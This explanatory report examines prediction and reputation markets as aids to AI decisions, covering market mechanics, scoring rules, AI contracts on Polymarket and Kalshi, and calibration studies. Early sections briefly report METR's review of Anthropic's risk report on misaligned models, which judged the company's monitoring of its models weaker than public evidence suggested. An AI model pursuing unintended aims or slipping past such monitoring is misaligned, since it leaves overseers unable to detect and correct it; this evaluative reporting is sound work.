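# Prediction markets and reputation markets as aids to decisions about AI

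## What these markets are and which AI decisions they could inform

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens, such as a party winning an election, a central bank cutting its rate, or a company releasing a new AI model before a certain date. The price of a contract gives a running estimate of how likely the event is. In a reputation market, people or firms stake their reputations on claims that can be checked, and gain or lose standing depending on whether they were right. Economists have run small prediction markets since the late 1980s, and by 2026 commercial ones handled billions of dollars a month, mostly on sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections. Both kinds of market could help with decisions about AI because the people who built a model know most about what it can do, and how safely, while many of the decisions that depend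 on this knowledge fall to others.

### What developers know and others do not

Regulators, customers and investors learn about AI models largely from what the developers choose to publish. In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies. The work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed that autumn how much this matters.

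In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report in which it judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their makers did not intend) was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, drew on the company's internal version of that report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But examples found only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report could not have made that correction. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic omitted the examples to keep the specific weaknesses out of search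 indexes and training data.

A second case followed in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared a good deal of internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details would help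 other developers go faster.

So a conclusion can often be shared outside an organization when the evidence for it cannot. A market might help here, because someone who knows that a safeguard is weak can trade on that knowledge and move the price without describing the weakness. But the price moves only if someone who knows something, or can work it out from outside, is willing and allowed to trade. The price also comes without the explanation an auditor can give for a verdict.

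### Four decisions that turn on this knowledge

The first decision these markets could inform is whether to release a model or hold it back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes such a case. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it gave them only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Amodei says the company probably lost a good part of a lead of several months by waiting.

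A probability bears directly on such a choice. Suppose that a month's delay costs a developer $40 million, and that a successful attack on the model's safeguards in that month would do $500 million of damage. Delay is worth its cost if the chance of such an attack exceeds 40/500, or 8%. A market probability of 3% would favor releasing now, and one of 20% would favor waiting. The developer needs the chance of an attack *if it releases the model*, and estimating that from prices requires a decision market, a set of markets with one for each option. The developer would also like to know how soon a rival will release an equally capable model, since waiting protects people less when one is about to appear anyway.

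A regulator deciding whether to require outside testing above some level of capability does not know how soon models will reach that level or whether developers will report it promptly. The METR reviews suggest that competent people with the same private documents can disagree about whether a threshold has already been crossed. A market could give the regulator a date to plan around, though it cannot settle what the threshold should mean.

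Customers make smaller and more frequent decisions. A hospital group comparing two AI suppliers might find one cheaper by $200,000 a year but estimate that losing its supplier mid-contract would cost $2 million. The cheaper supplier is the better choice unless its yearly chance of failing, or of having to withdraw its product, is more than ten percentage points higher than the other's. The suppliers have the best information about this risk, but also a strong incentive to reassure customers.

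The remaining decision is which research projects to fund, based on how likely they are to produce a result that holds up. A funder can use a market to rank proposals, or it can put money into a market on the research question itself and let laboratories work out whether they can profit by answering it.

These are potential uses. Asterisk (2026) examined the AI contracts on the two largest platforms and found them too poor to help anyone choose a model provider or an AI regulation. Its author, a long-standing enthusiast who set up Google's current internal prediction market, thinks better contracts could emerge because there is clearly demand for such information.

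### From contract to probability

People trade event contracts, which usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A contract is created when two people take opposite sides. For example, one pays 40 cents for "yes" and the other pays 60 cents for "no". The exchange holds the dollar until the resolution, the official decision on whether the event happened, and then gives it to the winner.

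Most large exchanges match traders through an order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy or sell. Suppose the contract is "Developer X releases its next flagship model by 30 June". Buyers have bid for 200 contracts at 38 cents each and 500 at 37. Sellers are asking 40 cents each for 100 contracts, 42 for another 300 and 46 for 600 more. As Asterisk explains, the market probability is usually read as the midpoint between what buyers will pay and what sellers will accept, here 39%. Someone who wants 400 contracts at once buys everything on offer at 40 and 42 cents for $166. The lowest ask is now 46 cents, so the midpoint rises to 42%. If ten times as many contracts had been waiting at each price, the same purchase would not have moved the midpoint. This capacity to absorb trades is called liquidity. Some platforms supply it with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price,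 instead of relying on waiting orders.

A trader who believes the chance is 60% and buys at 40 cents expects to gain 60 cents six times in ten and lose her 40 cents four times in ten. Her expected profit is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = 20 cents a contract. In general, a trader with belief *p* who buys at price *c* expects to make *p* − *c*, so she has reason to keep buying until the price reaches her own estimate. A trader who puts the chance at 25% has reason to buy "no" instead. He can do so for 62 cents, the counterpart of the 38-cent bid for "yes", and expects to make 75 − 62 = 13 cents.

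A common model of how these opposing pressures set the price assumes that traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which gamblers call the Kelly rule. Under this rule, people bet more when their edge is larger but never stake everything. At price *c*, a trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *p* wants *w*(*p* − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *c*)) contracts, where a negative number means "no" contracts. The market clears when these demands add up to zero, which happens when *c* equals the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If one trader has $1,000 and believes 30%, and another has $3,000 and believes 70%, the price is 60 cents. The poorer trader spends $500 on 1,250 "no" contracts and the richer one spends $750 on 1,250 "yes" contracts.

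A market probability is in this sense an opinion poll weighted by money. This weighting can be a defect, but the weights change as bets are settled. If the event happens, the trader who believed 70% ends up with $3,500 of the $4,000, and her weight on the next question rises from 75% to 87.5%. Influence over later prices thus shifts from people who are often wrong to people who are often right.

### When price and probability part

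Fees are the simplest reason for a gap between a contract's price and the probability of the event. If a trade costs two cents, nobody whose estimate lies between 38% and 42% can expect to profit by trading at 40 cents, so the price shows the probability to within two percentage points at best.

Hedging pushes prices away from what traders believe. A software firm that relies on a single AI model might pay 15 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the model is withdrawn, even though it thinks the chance is only 10%. The firm expects to lose five cents on each contract, but it accepts the loss for the same reason people buy fire insurance: the money arrives when it is needed. Many such buyers will hold the price above anyone's honest estimate. *Could Gambling Save Science*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1990), describes a hedge that would push the price down instead. In 1989 two chemists announced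 that they had achieved cold fusion, or nuclear fusion in a jar, and a few people thought of starting companies to exploit it. A founder could bet against cold fusion, and so risk money only on the company's ability to develop the technology if it was real.

Risk aversion makes informed traders stop trading too early. Under the Kelly rule, a trader with $1,000 who thinks an event is 60% likely and sees a price of 40 cents spends about $333, even though she would expect a profit on every further contract. If she is the only informed trader and has little money compared with everyone else, the price barely moves. This matters for AI questions because an engineer who has seen a test fail may well have less money than the people guessing about it. Risk aversion can also raise the price of a contract that pays out in a disaster above what its odds justify, if the disaster would make most traders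 poorer together.

A price can still be useful as a probability, but a reader should be slow to act on a gap of two or three points and should ask who has a reason to take each side of the trade.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The table gives Brier scores for two forecasters on three invented questions. The last question involves Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' blind votes.

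| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | Squared gap | Forecaster B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X releases its model by 30 June | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| A regulator opens an inquiry into X this year | 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| X's model leads Arena on 31 December | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Brier score | | | 0.10 | | 0.22 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so B did only a little better than that. B's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, still looks perfect, because B gave each event a two-in-three chance and two of the three took place. But B cannot tell the likely events from the unlikely one, as A can. Three questions are far too few to show whether A is calibrated. Testing that takes a long list of questions, on which roughly 80% of the events that A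 put at 80% should happen.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe rather than exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* = *p*.

A market's price changes all the time, so anyone scoring its accuracy has to choose which moment's price to use. Asterisk used prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. Scores on different sets of questions can't be compared, because some questions are harder than others, and a platform full of questions with near-certain answers will get a good Brier score.

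### Three kinds of platform

Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Both are large, but most of their trading has nothing to do with useful forecasts. Asterisk found that sports betting makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for over 80% of Polymarket's. Manifold uses play money. Its users risk only site currency and their place in the rankings, and they can open a market on practically anything, so they can easily ask narrow technical questions about AI that no commercial exchange would list.

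Metaculus has no prices. Forecasters submit probabilities, and the site combines them into a community forecast and scores each person afterwards. A lone expert can forecast an obscure question without waiting for someone to bet against. The weakness is that careless forecasters lose only points. Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts in more than ten years, but its former technology chief, who wrote the Asterisk article, says they have had little effect on institutions.

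The article could not determine whether using real money improves forecasts, because the platforms share too few questions for a fair comparison. Its author now runs a company that sells AI forecasting, so he has some incentive to find fault with markets, but anyone can easily confirm the lack of overlap.

### Where the idea comes from

The theory behind these markets goes back to an argument the economist Friedrich Hayek made in 1945. Knowledge relevant to economic decisions is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is local and hard to put into words, so no central planner can collect it. Prices convey some of it. When a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers begin to use less without needing to know why the price rose.

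Hanson proposed creating prices for claims. He dates the idea to the autumn of 1988, and his 1990 paper applied it to science. He thought science rewarded people more for telling a good story and pleasing insiders than for being right. He wanted academics to back their claims with at least token bets, newspapers to report the odds as the state of expert opinion, and someone to keep statistics on how well each person did. He found a precedent from about 1651, when chemical physicians shut out of the English medical schools challenged the established doctors to a bet of 300 florins. The two sides would divide several hundred patients by lot, treat half each and compare the number of funerals.

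Hanson's best illustration is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast among geologists, decades before they accepted it. Hanson imagines Wegener opening a market on his theory and offering a small bet at odds of one to four, the equivalent of a standing bid of 20 cents on a $1 contract. Opponents who call the theory impossible must then either bet against him or let a 20% chance stand as the published consensus.

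The paper illustrates the use of these markets to funders with a hypothetical example about the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. A foundation subsidises a market on whether the mass exceeds a certain value, and the price stands near 5%. A laboratory spends $300,000 over three years on an experiment and learns privately that the chance is at most 0.1%. Before publishing, it bets against a high mass, driving the price from 4% to 2.5%. It then publishes, waits for the price to fall to 0.7%, and sells, making $400,000. The foundation has paid for an answer without choosing a scientist or a method. With $1 contracts, however, the laboratory would need a lot of capital. It would gain only about two and a half cents on each contract, so it would have to hold some 16 million of them, at a cost of around $15 million. Hanson calls such a subsidy an "information prize" in *Idea Futures*,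 a web page he began in 1996.

By then play-money sites had started to appear. In 2000 Hanson proposed that governments use markets to judge whether policies deliver what they promise, a system he named futarchy. Prediction markets gained academic respectability more slowly. In 2007 the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman, with other scholars, signed a statement that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". In 2008 Arrow, Hanson and some twenty colleagues argued for them in the journal *Science* and asked American regulators to allow small research markets.

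### Reputation markets, broad and narrow

Hanson's 1990 paper also proposes a reputation market in the broad sense, since he described betting as a formal way for scientists to stake their reputations. He wanted credit to be conserved to some degree, so that nobody could win it by backing every claim, and he wanted a correct opinion to earn more when few people shared it. Contract prices do this automatically, since a person who buys at 20 cents and is right gains 80 cents, while one who buys at 90 gains only 10. Reputation can also be staked without money, as when a developer publishes a forecast of its own safety incidents and has an outsider score the forecast a year later.

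In the narrow sense, a reputation market is a market for contracts on someone's future rating. For example, an independent body might grade AI developers from 0 to 100 each December on how fully they disclosed incidents, and a contract might pay one cent for each point of a firm's grade. A price of 62 cents would mean that traders expect a grade of about 62, so the price is an average rather than a probability. It can fall on the day a firm hides something, months before the grade comes out.

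Reputations in AI are currently judged much more loosely. In the exchange that thezvi reprints, Nathan Calvin lists conduct that counts against Anthropic, including a revised safety policy that gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down, and Amodei answers with a list of choices that cost the company money. Each man decides which actions to count and how much weight to give them. A reputation market would need claims that both had to accept as right or wrong afterwards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra adds that the science of measuring whether AI systems might escape human control is very young, so the shortage of checkable claims is only partly the companies' fault.

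## What AI markets trade today and how accurate they are

People trade millions of dollars' worth of contracts on checkable claims about AI companies. Most of the claims concern rankings, release dates and share prices. Few contracts cover safety, and hardly anyone trades them.

### Rankings, release dates and share prices

The busiest AI contracts pay out according to which company or model is best on a certain day, which Polymarket and Kalshi both define as first on Arena's text leaderboard. Every month Polymarket lists one contract per company, while Kalshi lists one for each of several named models. The monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million of trading on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi between August 2025 and October 2026. Google won every month on Polymarket up to January 2026, Anthropic won the next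 eight, and Google won again in October. Trading fell from $36 million on the December 2025 contracts to $4 million on the October 2026 contracts.

Kalshi's lists of models can leave out the winner, as they did in July, September and October 2026. People had traded $1.7 million of the July contracts, all of which lost. Adding up the prices of the listed Claude models would have given a wrong estimate of Anthropic's chances, even if each price was a fair estimate for the model it named.

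Traders can also bet on who will lead at the end of the year. *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026), an article in the Brazilian sports newspaper Lance!, reported that trading in Kalshi's contracts had reached $8.7 million by 14 August 2026. Prices then implied a chance of about 66% for Anthropic's Claude, 14.5% for ChatGPT and 9% for Grok. Humphries's *Best AI Model Odds* (2026) reported that Anthropic stood at about 75% on Polymarket on 27 September. Two months later, Google's models held the top three places on Arena. The contracts settle on 31 December.

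Markets on release dates draw less money, but their prices are easier to use. In mid-August Kalshi's traders put the chance that Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro at 1% before 16 August, 6% before 21 August and 27% before the end of the month. Subtracting each figure from the next, and the last from 100%, gives a rough schedule of 5% for 16 to 20 August, 21% for the rest of the month and 73% for a later date. A rival deciding whether to delay its own model would want a schedule like this, although it could not tell from a product name how capable the product would be. Lance! reports that people had traded almost $490,000 on the Gemini question and $1.9 million on when Anthropic would release its restricted Mythos model to the public, which traders thought only 17% likely before 2027.

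Contracts on benchmark scores are much smaller. In June 2026, Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* showed $95,000 of trading across five contracts on how high the top Arena score would go, with only $38 from the previous 24 hours. Struct's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* listed 106 traders on the contract for a score of 1,600.

Anthropic's stock market listing led to many new contracts. On 28 October CNA reported $6 million of trading in contracts on the date of the listing and about $3 million in contracts on the company's value at the close of its first day. Kalshi's contract on whether Anthropic or OpenAI would list first had OpenAI at 84% in May and Anthropic at 90% in August, after Anthropic had filed its papers.

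Some prices were based on little trading, even where the market's total was large. In early November Polymarket showed $6.5 million of trading on the listing date, of which $13,000 was in the contract for a listing by 23 November. The site displayed a 49% chance for that contract, which was the midpoint between a bid of 35 cents and an ask of 62 cents. It displayed a 23% chance of a listing by 19 November, the day the shares began trading.

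Traders did worse at predicting the price. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had $319,000 of trading by 4 November, when traders gave a 66% chance to a valuation between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion and 2% to anything under $1.25 trillion. Anthropic issued its shares at $83 two weeks later. The share count implied in *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article from the day of the listing, puts the company's value at about $1.1 trillion at that price. If the issue price is the right measure, the valuation fell in the range that traders had thought about 2% likely. They had traded only $12,000 on that range.

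A few contracts are about what governments will do. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. Kalshi published odds on when Fable 5 would return, and the model came back on 1 July. Struct shows $132,000 of trading on whether a moratorium on AI data centers would pass before 2027.

### What the volumes measure

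Trading volume is a poor guide to how much money people have at risk. DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract at its $1 face value, so buying 100 contracts at 2 cents costs $2 but adds $100 to the total. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), a study of Polymarket's trading records, cites a 2025 research note according to which the exchange's volume "is being double-counted".

Some of the trading also carries almost no information. People traded $29 million on the best model of January 2026, and according to Accrue, $7.5 million of that was on Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company that was never likely to win. Betting against a near-certain loser can be a sensible way to earn a fraction of a cent per contract, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether Google or Anthropic will lead.

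Asterisk puts trading on which lab would lead on a given date at $25 million, using data up to 8 March 2026. Polymarket's reported totals for August 2025 to February 2026 alone come to $110 million. Halving that to correct for double-counting would still leave a large gap, some of which Asterisk's filters may explain. The figures are most reliable for comparing contracts on the same exchange. On Kalshi, for example, trading on the year's best AI came to $8.7 million, compared with the $24.2 billion that Fortune (2026) reports for the football World Cup.

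### Contracts on safety

Contracts on safety incidents or broken safety commitments are hard to find. The closest is a Kalshi contract on whether an AI company will pause its work for safety reasons before 2027. Under Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* terms, it pays $1 if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses the development or training of any model, or "any other AI research, for safety reasons". Kalshi settles the contract using the companies' own announcements and reporting in *The New York Times*.

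ClearMarket, a site that catalogs event contracts, put the contract's total volume at $5,019 in June 2026, when its price was about 10 cents. Longterm Wiki had given about $27,000 in February. Both could be right if the smaller figure is money spent and the larger one counts contracts at face value, since 27,000 contracts at an average of 19 cents would cost about $5,000. Either total is small. Under Kalshi's terms, a single member's position draws the exchange's attention at $25,000, about as much as everyone together had traded by the larger count.

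Traders also complained that the terms are unclear, because companies often delay a release for safety reasons without announcing a pause. In 2025, a play-money site ran a narrower question on whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause in all training runs above a certain size. Mantic's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* shows that the question had 57 traders and stood at 12%.

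Such prices can still reach a wide audience. On 10 October 2026 Polymarket posted on social media that there was a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors in chips and data centers that this was far too high to ignore. The article did not mention how much money was behind the price or what would count as a pause. Investors need both facts, because a few hundred dollars can move the price of a contract as thin as Kalshi's, and a short delay to one project is very different from a halt to all training.

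### What first place on Arena means

To vote on Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which is related to the Elo ratings used in chess. Beating a strong opponent raises a model's score more than beating a weak one. On the usual Elo scale, a model with score *a* wins against a model with score *b* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

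On 24 November the top three models, all Google's, scored 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. By the formula, voters would prefer the first to the second about 51.6% of the time, but Kalshi would pay $1 on the first and nothing on the second. Both exchanges use the leaderboard without "style control", an adjustment for features such as length and formatting, so a model can gain places by writing answers that look better. If two companies are still tied after Polymarket's other tie-breaks, alphabetical order decides the winner.

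A vote can only reflect what the voter can judge. Most people can tell which of two short emails they prefer, but few will check a long proof or notice that a program will fail under heavy use. Arena's text votes also don't test whether a model can work alone for a day on a large task. Asterisk says that AI experts do not consider Arena a credible measure of the best AI, because it relies on votes instead of objective task scores. A big gap in scores shows that people prefer one model's answers, which is useful to a company building a chatbot, but the contracts pay on first place however small the gap.

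Arena also leaves out models that the public cannot use. Anthropic released Fable 5, at the time its most advanced model for general use, on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. Kalshi's winner that month was a version of the older Claude Opus 4.6, as in each of the four months before. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to approved organizations because of the risks in cybersecurity and biology, so it could not compete. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would care most about a model like that, but could not learn from a contract on the "best AI" when one will exist.

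Exchanges use Arena's ranking to settle bets because it is public and leaves little room for argument over who won. But Arena voters don't check whether a model would help plan a cyberattack or conceal its own mistakes. A model that refuses a dangerous request may well lose the vote to one that answers it, so trying to finish first could give a developer a small reason to weaken its safeguards. People can also rig the votes, but even if they didn't, a hospital should not read a high price for a company as a sign that its models are safe.

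### How accurate the prices are

Polymarket's chief executive has called the site "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Dan Schwarz, who wrote the Asterisk article, tested whether the influx of money has made prices on useful questions more accurate. He began with about 194,000 markets that ran on Polymarket and Kalshi between January 2024 and 8 March 2026. He removed categories he considered never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices, celebrities and weather, which left 13,500. He then had AI tools from his own company sort these by the kind of information they offered, changing the criteria until the results satisfied him. That left 6,797 potentially useful markets, of which 5,703 had settled. He compared the settled markets' prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes.

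Markets with more trading were more accurate only among the roughly one quarter of markets that lasted 90 days or longer. In shorter markets, Schwarz found no statistically significant relationship. He suggests that the busiest short markets may be on entertaining topics that attract poorly informed traders, or that a few people betting thousands of dollars each may account for much of the volume. Accuracy on useful questions improved until early 2025 but not since. Trading in the median useful market fell from $81,000 around the 2024 US election to $42,000.

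Schwarz used his own judgment to decide which markets were useful, and the 2025 questions may have been harder than the 2024 ones. The link between money and accuracy in longer markets may not be causal, since people may prefer to trade on questions that are easier to predict. Still, three-quarters of his sample doesn't support the exchanges' claim that more money brings more accuracy.

Larger studies of calibration do not report results for AI separately either. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzes 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi up to the end of 2025. It converts each price *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and estimates the power *b* that would make the odds match how often the events happened. If *b* is 1, the prices are calibrated. If it is more than 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favorites win more often than their prices imply and outsiders less often. On Kalshi,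 *b* averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before. It also varied greatly by subject. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every time before closing, while weather prices were too extreme in the last two days.

Le sorted Kalshi's contracts into six subjects, none of which is AI. On Polymarket, launches of new technology fall into a leftover category that contains 42.5% of the markets. *Polymarket-v1 Database* groups AI with hurricanes, space and medicine. Anyone who wants to correct an AI price therefore has to guess which subject it resembles. The table applies Le's values of *b* for trades more than a month before closing to two of the Polymarket prices that Humphries reported on 27 September: 75 cents for Anthropic to lead Arena at the end of the year and 8 cents for Google to lead at the end of October. The table omits Le's second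 correction, for subjects in which "yes" wins too often or too rarely overall.

| If AI contracts behave like | *b* | 75 cents means | 8 cents means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.74 | 87% | 1.4% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 87% | 1.4% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 82% | 3.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.36 | 82% | 3.5% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 79% | 5.1% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 74% | 8.7% |

Google did lead at the end of October. An event with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so one surprise does not show that the price was wrong. Still, five of the six corrections would have moved a reader's estimate further from what happened. Le's estimates are also less precise than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades on one event all depend on the same outcome. After allowing for this, Le attributed about half of the variation in *b* to estimation noise. A reader who sees 75 cents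 on an AI contract several months ahead should allow for an error of about ten points.

Le also found that in Kalshi's political markets *b* was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than a hundred, so the largest trades took place at less well-calibrated prices. The pattern did not hold reliably on Polymarket, but like Schwarz's result, it counts somewhat against the idea that large sums of money make prices accurate.

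Bets on outsiders tend to cost more than they are worth, a pattern gamblers call the favorite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades. People who bought contracts below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while those who bought at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents. At that rate, an 8-cent contract is worth about 6.5 cents. But the loss on contracts below 10 cents shrank to 6.3 cents per dollar when the researchers weighted each contract equally, and became a gain of 4.1 cents when they first grouped related contracts by event.

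Grouping contracts on the same question matters for AI. The question of who would have the best model in January 2026 had 25 contracts, only one of which could pay out, so counting them separately treats one contest as 25. A study of AI prices that did this could make traders look very good at identifying losers, because most of the companies listed had no realistic chance of winning.

A price's accuracy also depends on when someone reads it. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million trades on Kalshi's sports contracts and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from calibration as the end approached. Moshrefi also found that parlays, single bets that pay only if several events all happen, cost more than the prices of the separate events imply, and that the markup grows with the number of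 events. So a price for a combination of AI events would probably overstate the chance that they all happen.

### Who uses the forecasts

Schwarz thinks prediction markets mainly lack people who want their forecasts. He found the healthiest demand for markets that track risks such as wars and bank failures, with 2,821 markets and $3.8 billion of trading. Energy traders and shipping companies can use these prices, and news organizations increasingly cite them. In other categories, he found plenty of trading but little sign that people used the forecasts. For example, 85% of the money in markets that help readers interpret economic and political news was on US interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast.

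The public health example supports the argument less well. In 2021 Kalshi listed weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended, but no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted them. Each contract drew only about $8,000 of trading, and some of the forecasts were bad. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one contract implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, and they did. A hospital would have been right to ignore these forecasts. Poor forecasts drive users away, and without users there is little reason to pay for better ones, so it is hard to blame either the markets or the health institutions alone.

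Schwarz describes one decision of his own that a forecast changed. In February 2020 he learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus, a forecasting site without prices, and canceled a trip that would have left him stranded. He needed nobody's permission to act on the forecast, but a regulator who wanted to delay a model because of a price would have to persuade colleagues and perhaps a court, and a price comes without reasons she could give them. Schwarz, whose company sells AI forecasts, expects people to prefer chatbots because they can explain their forecasts and answer questions.

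There is better evidence that prices change what people believe. When the Pentagon moved to treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* judged how badly the move had hurt the company from market prices, which fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%. CNA reports that contracts on Anthropic's listing were influencing how small investors speculated on it. Fortune says that roughly 75% of the people who visit Kalshi are not trading, although this was during a World Cup, when many were presumably there for the football. Markets may also influence the people who trade in them. Schwarz cites a 2023 study by Cerf and colleagues in which taking part in a market on climate outcomes made people more willing to support costly climate policies.

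Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests instead in another *Mantic Monday* column that accurate markets may have had so little effect because they cover the wrong questions. He thinks the important disagreements include whether AI will be misaligned, whether making models bigger will lead to human-level AI, and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. Such questions take years to answer, depend on a choice nobody has made yet, or are hard to settle at all. He also acknowledges that officials may already be adjusting their plans slightly in response to market prices without anyone noticing.

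For AI, Alexander's explanation fits the contracts better than Schwarz's does. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers wants to know how likely each is to withdraw its product in the next year. The price of a contract on which model will rank first in Arena does not help, however accurate it is. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was the kind of event the hospital fears. Kalshi's traders were soon betting on when the model would return. A business that depended on it could have used the price to decide whether to wait or switch, but the bets came too late to help it choose its original supplier.

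## Scoring forecasters by their record

When nobody trades on a question, a decision-maker can still ask people for a probability and give more weight to those who have been right before. For example, a hospital choosing an AI supplier could ask twenty specialists how likely each supplier is to withdraw its product within a year, then use their track records to decide whose answers to trust.

### From a dated claim to a weight

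A forecaster's record starts with a claim that has a date and a probability, such as "70% that Developer X releases its next flagship model by 30 June". On that date, someone chosen beforehand decides whether the event happened. The forecaster then gets a score, which goes on a public list with all her earlier ones. Readers give more weight to forecasters who score well.

A simple rule for setting the weights is to multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability she gave to what happened, then rescale so that the weights add up to one. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights. Ana says 80%, Ben says 40%, and the event happens. Ana's weight rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds. If she says 30% on the next question and he says 60%, their weighted forecast is 40%.

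When traders bet by the Kelly rule, wealth shifts between them in exactly the same proportions. But Ana and Ben need no money, so an engineer with $1,000 in savings can count for as much as an investment fund if she has been right as often.

### Why honest forecasts score best, and when they don't

The rule only works if people report what they believe. The Brier score rewards them for doing so, and rearranging the expected score of a forecaster who believes *p* and states *q* shows why:

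*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

= *p* − 2*pq* + *q*²

= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

A lower score is better, and only the first term of the last line depends on the probability she reports. That term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 90% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, and some plausible rules lack it. If a contest scored people by the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 if she honestly said 70% and 0.30 if she falsely said 100%, so she would do best by claiming certainty. The log score, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score.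 A forecaster who gave 1% to an event that happened scores 4.6, against 0.7 for one who said 50%.

A prize for the best score can reward reckless guessing over honest forecasting. Suppose a contest has five questions, each truly a coin toss, and 100 honest entrants who answer 50% to everything and score 0.25. One more entrant answers each question 0% or 100% at random. Her expected score is twice as bad as theirs, but she beats them all if she gets at least four right, which happens about 19% of the time. With 100 questions, her chance falls below one in a million. Organizers can also spread the prize. In the Metaculus Cup, which an AI won in September 2026, the human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A good score still earns something under that arrangement, so entrants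 have less reason to gamble on a top one.

The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), causes a different problem because it depends only on the question. A forecaster who knows the exact odds can expect to score 0.21 on events with a 70% chance and about 0.02 on events with a 2% chance. Anyone can therefore get a very good average by answering only questions whose answers are nearly certain, such as "Will a leading AI developer close down this month?"

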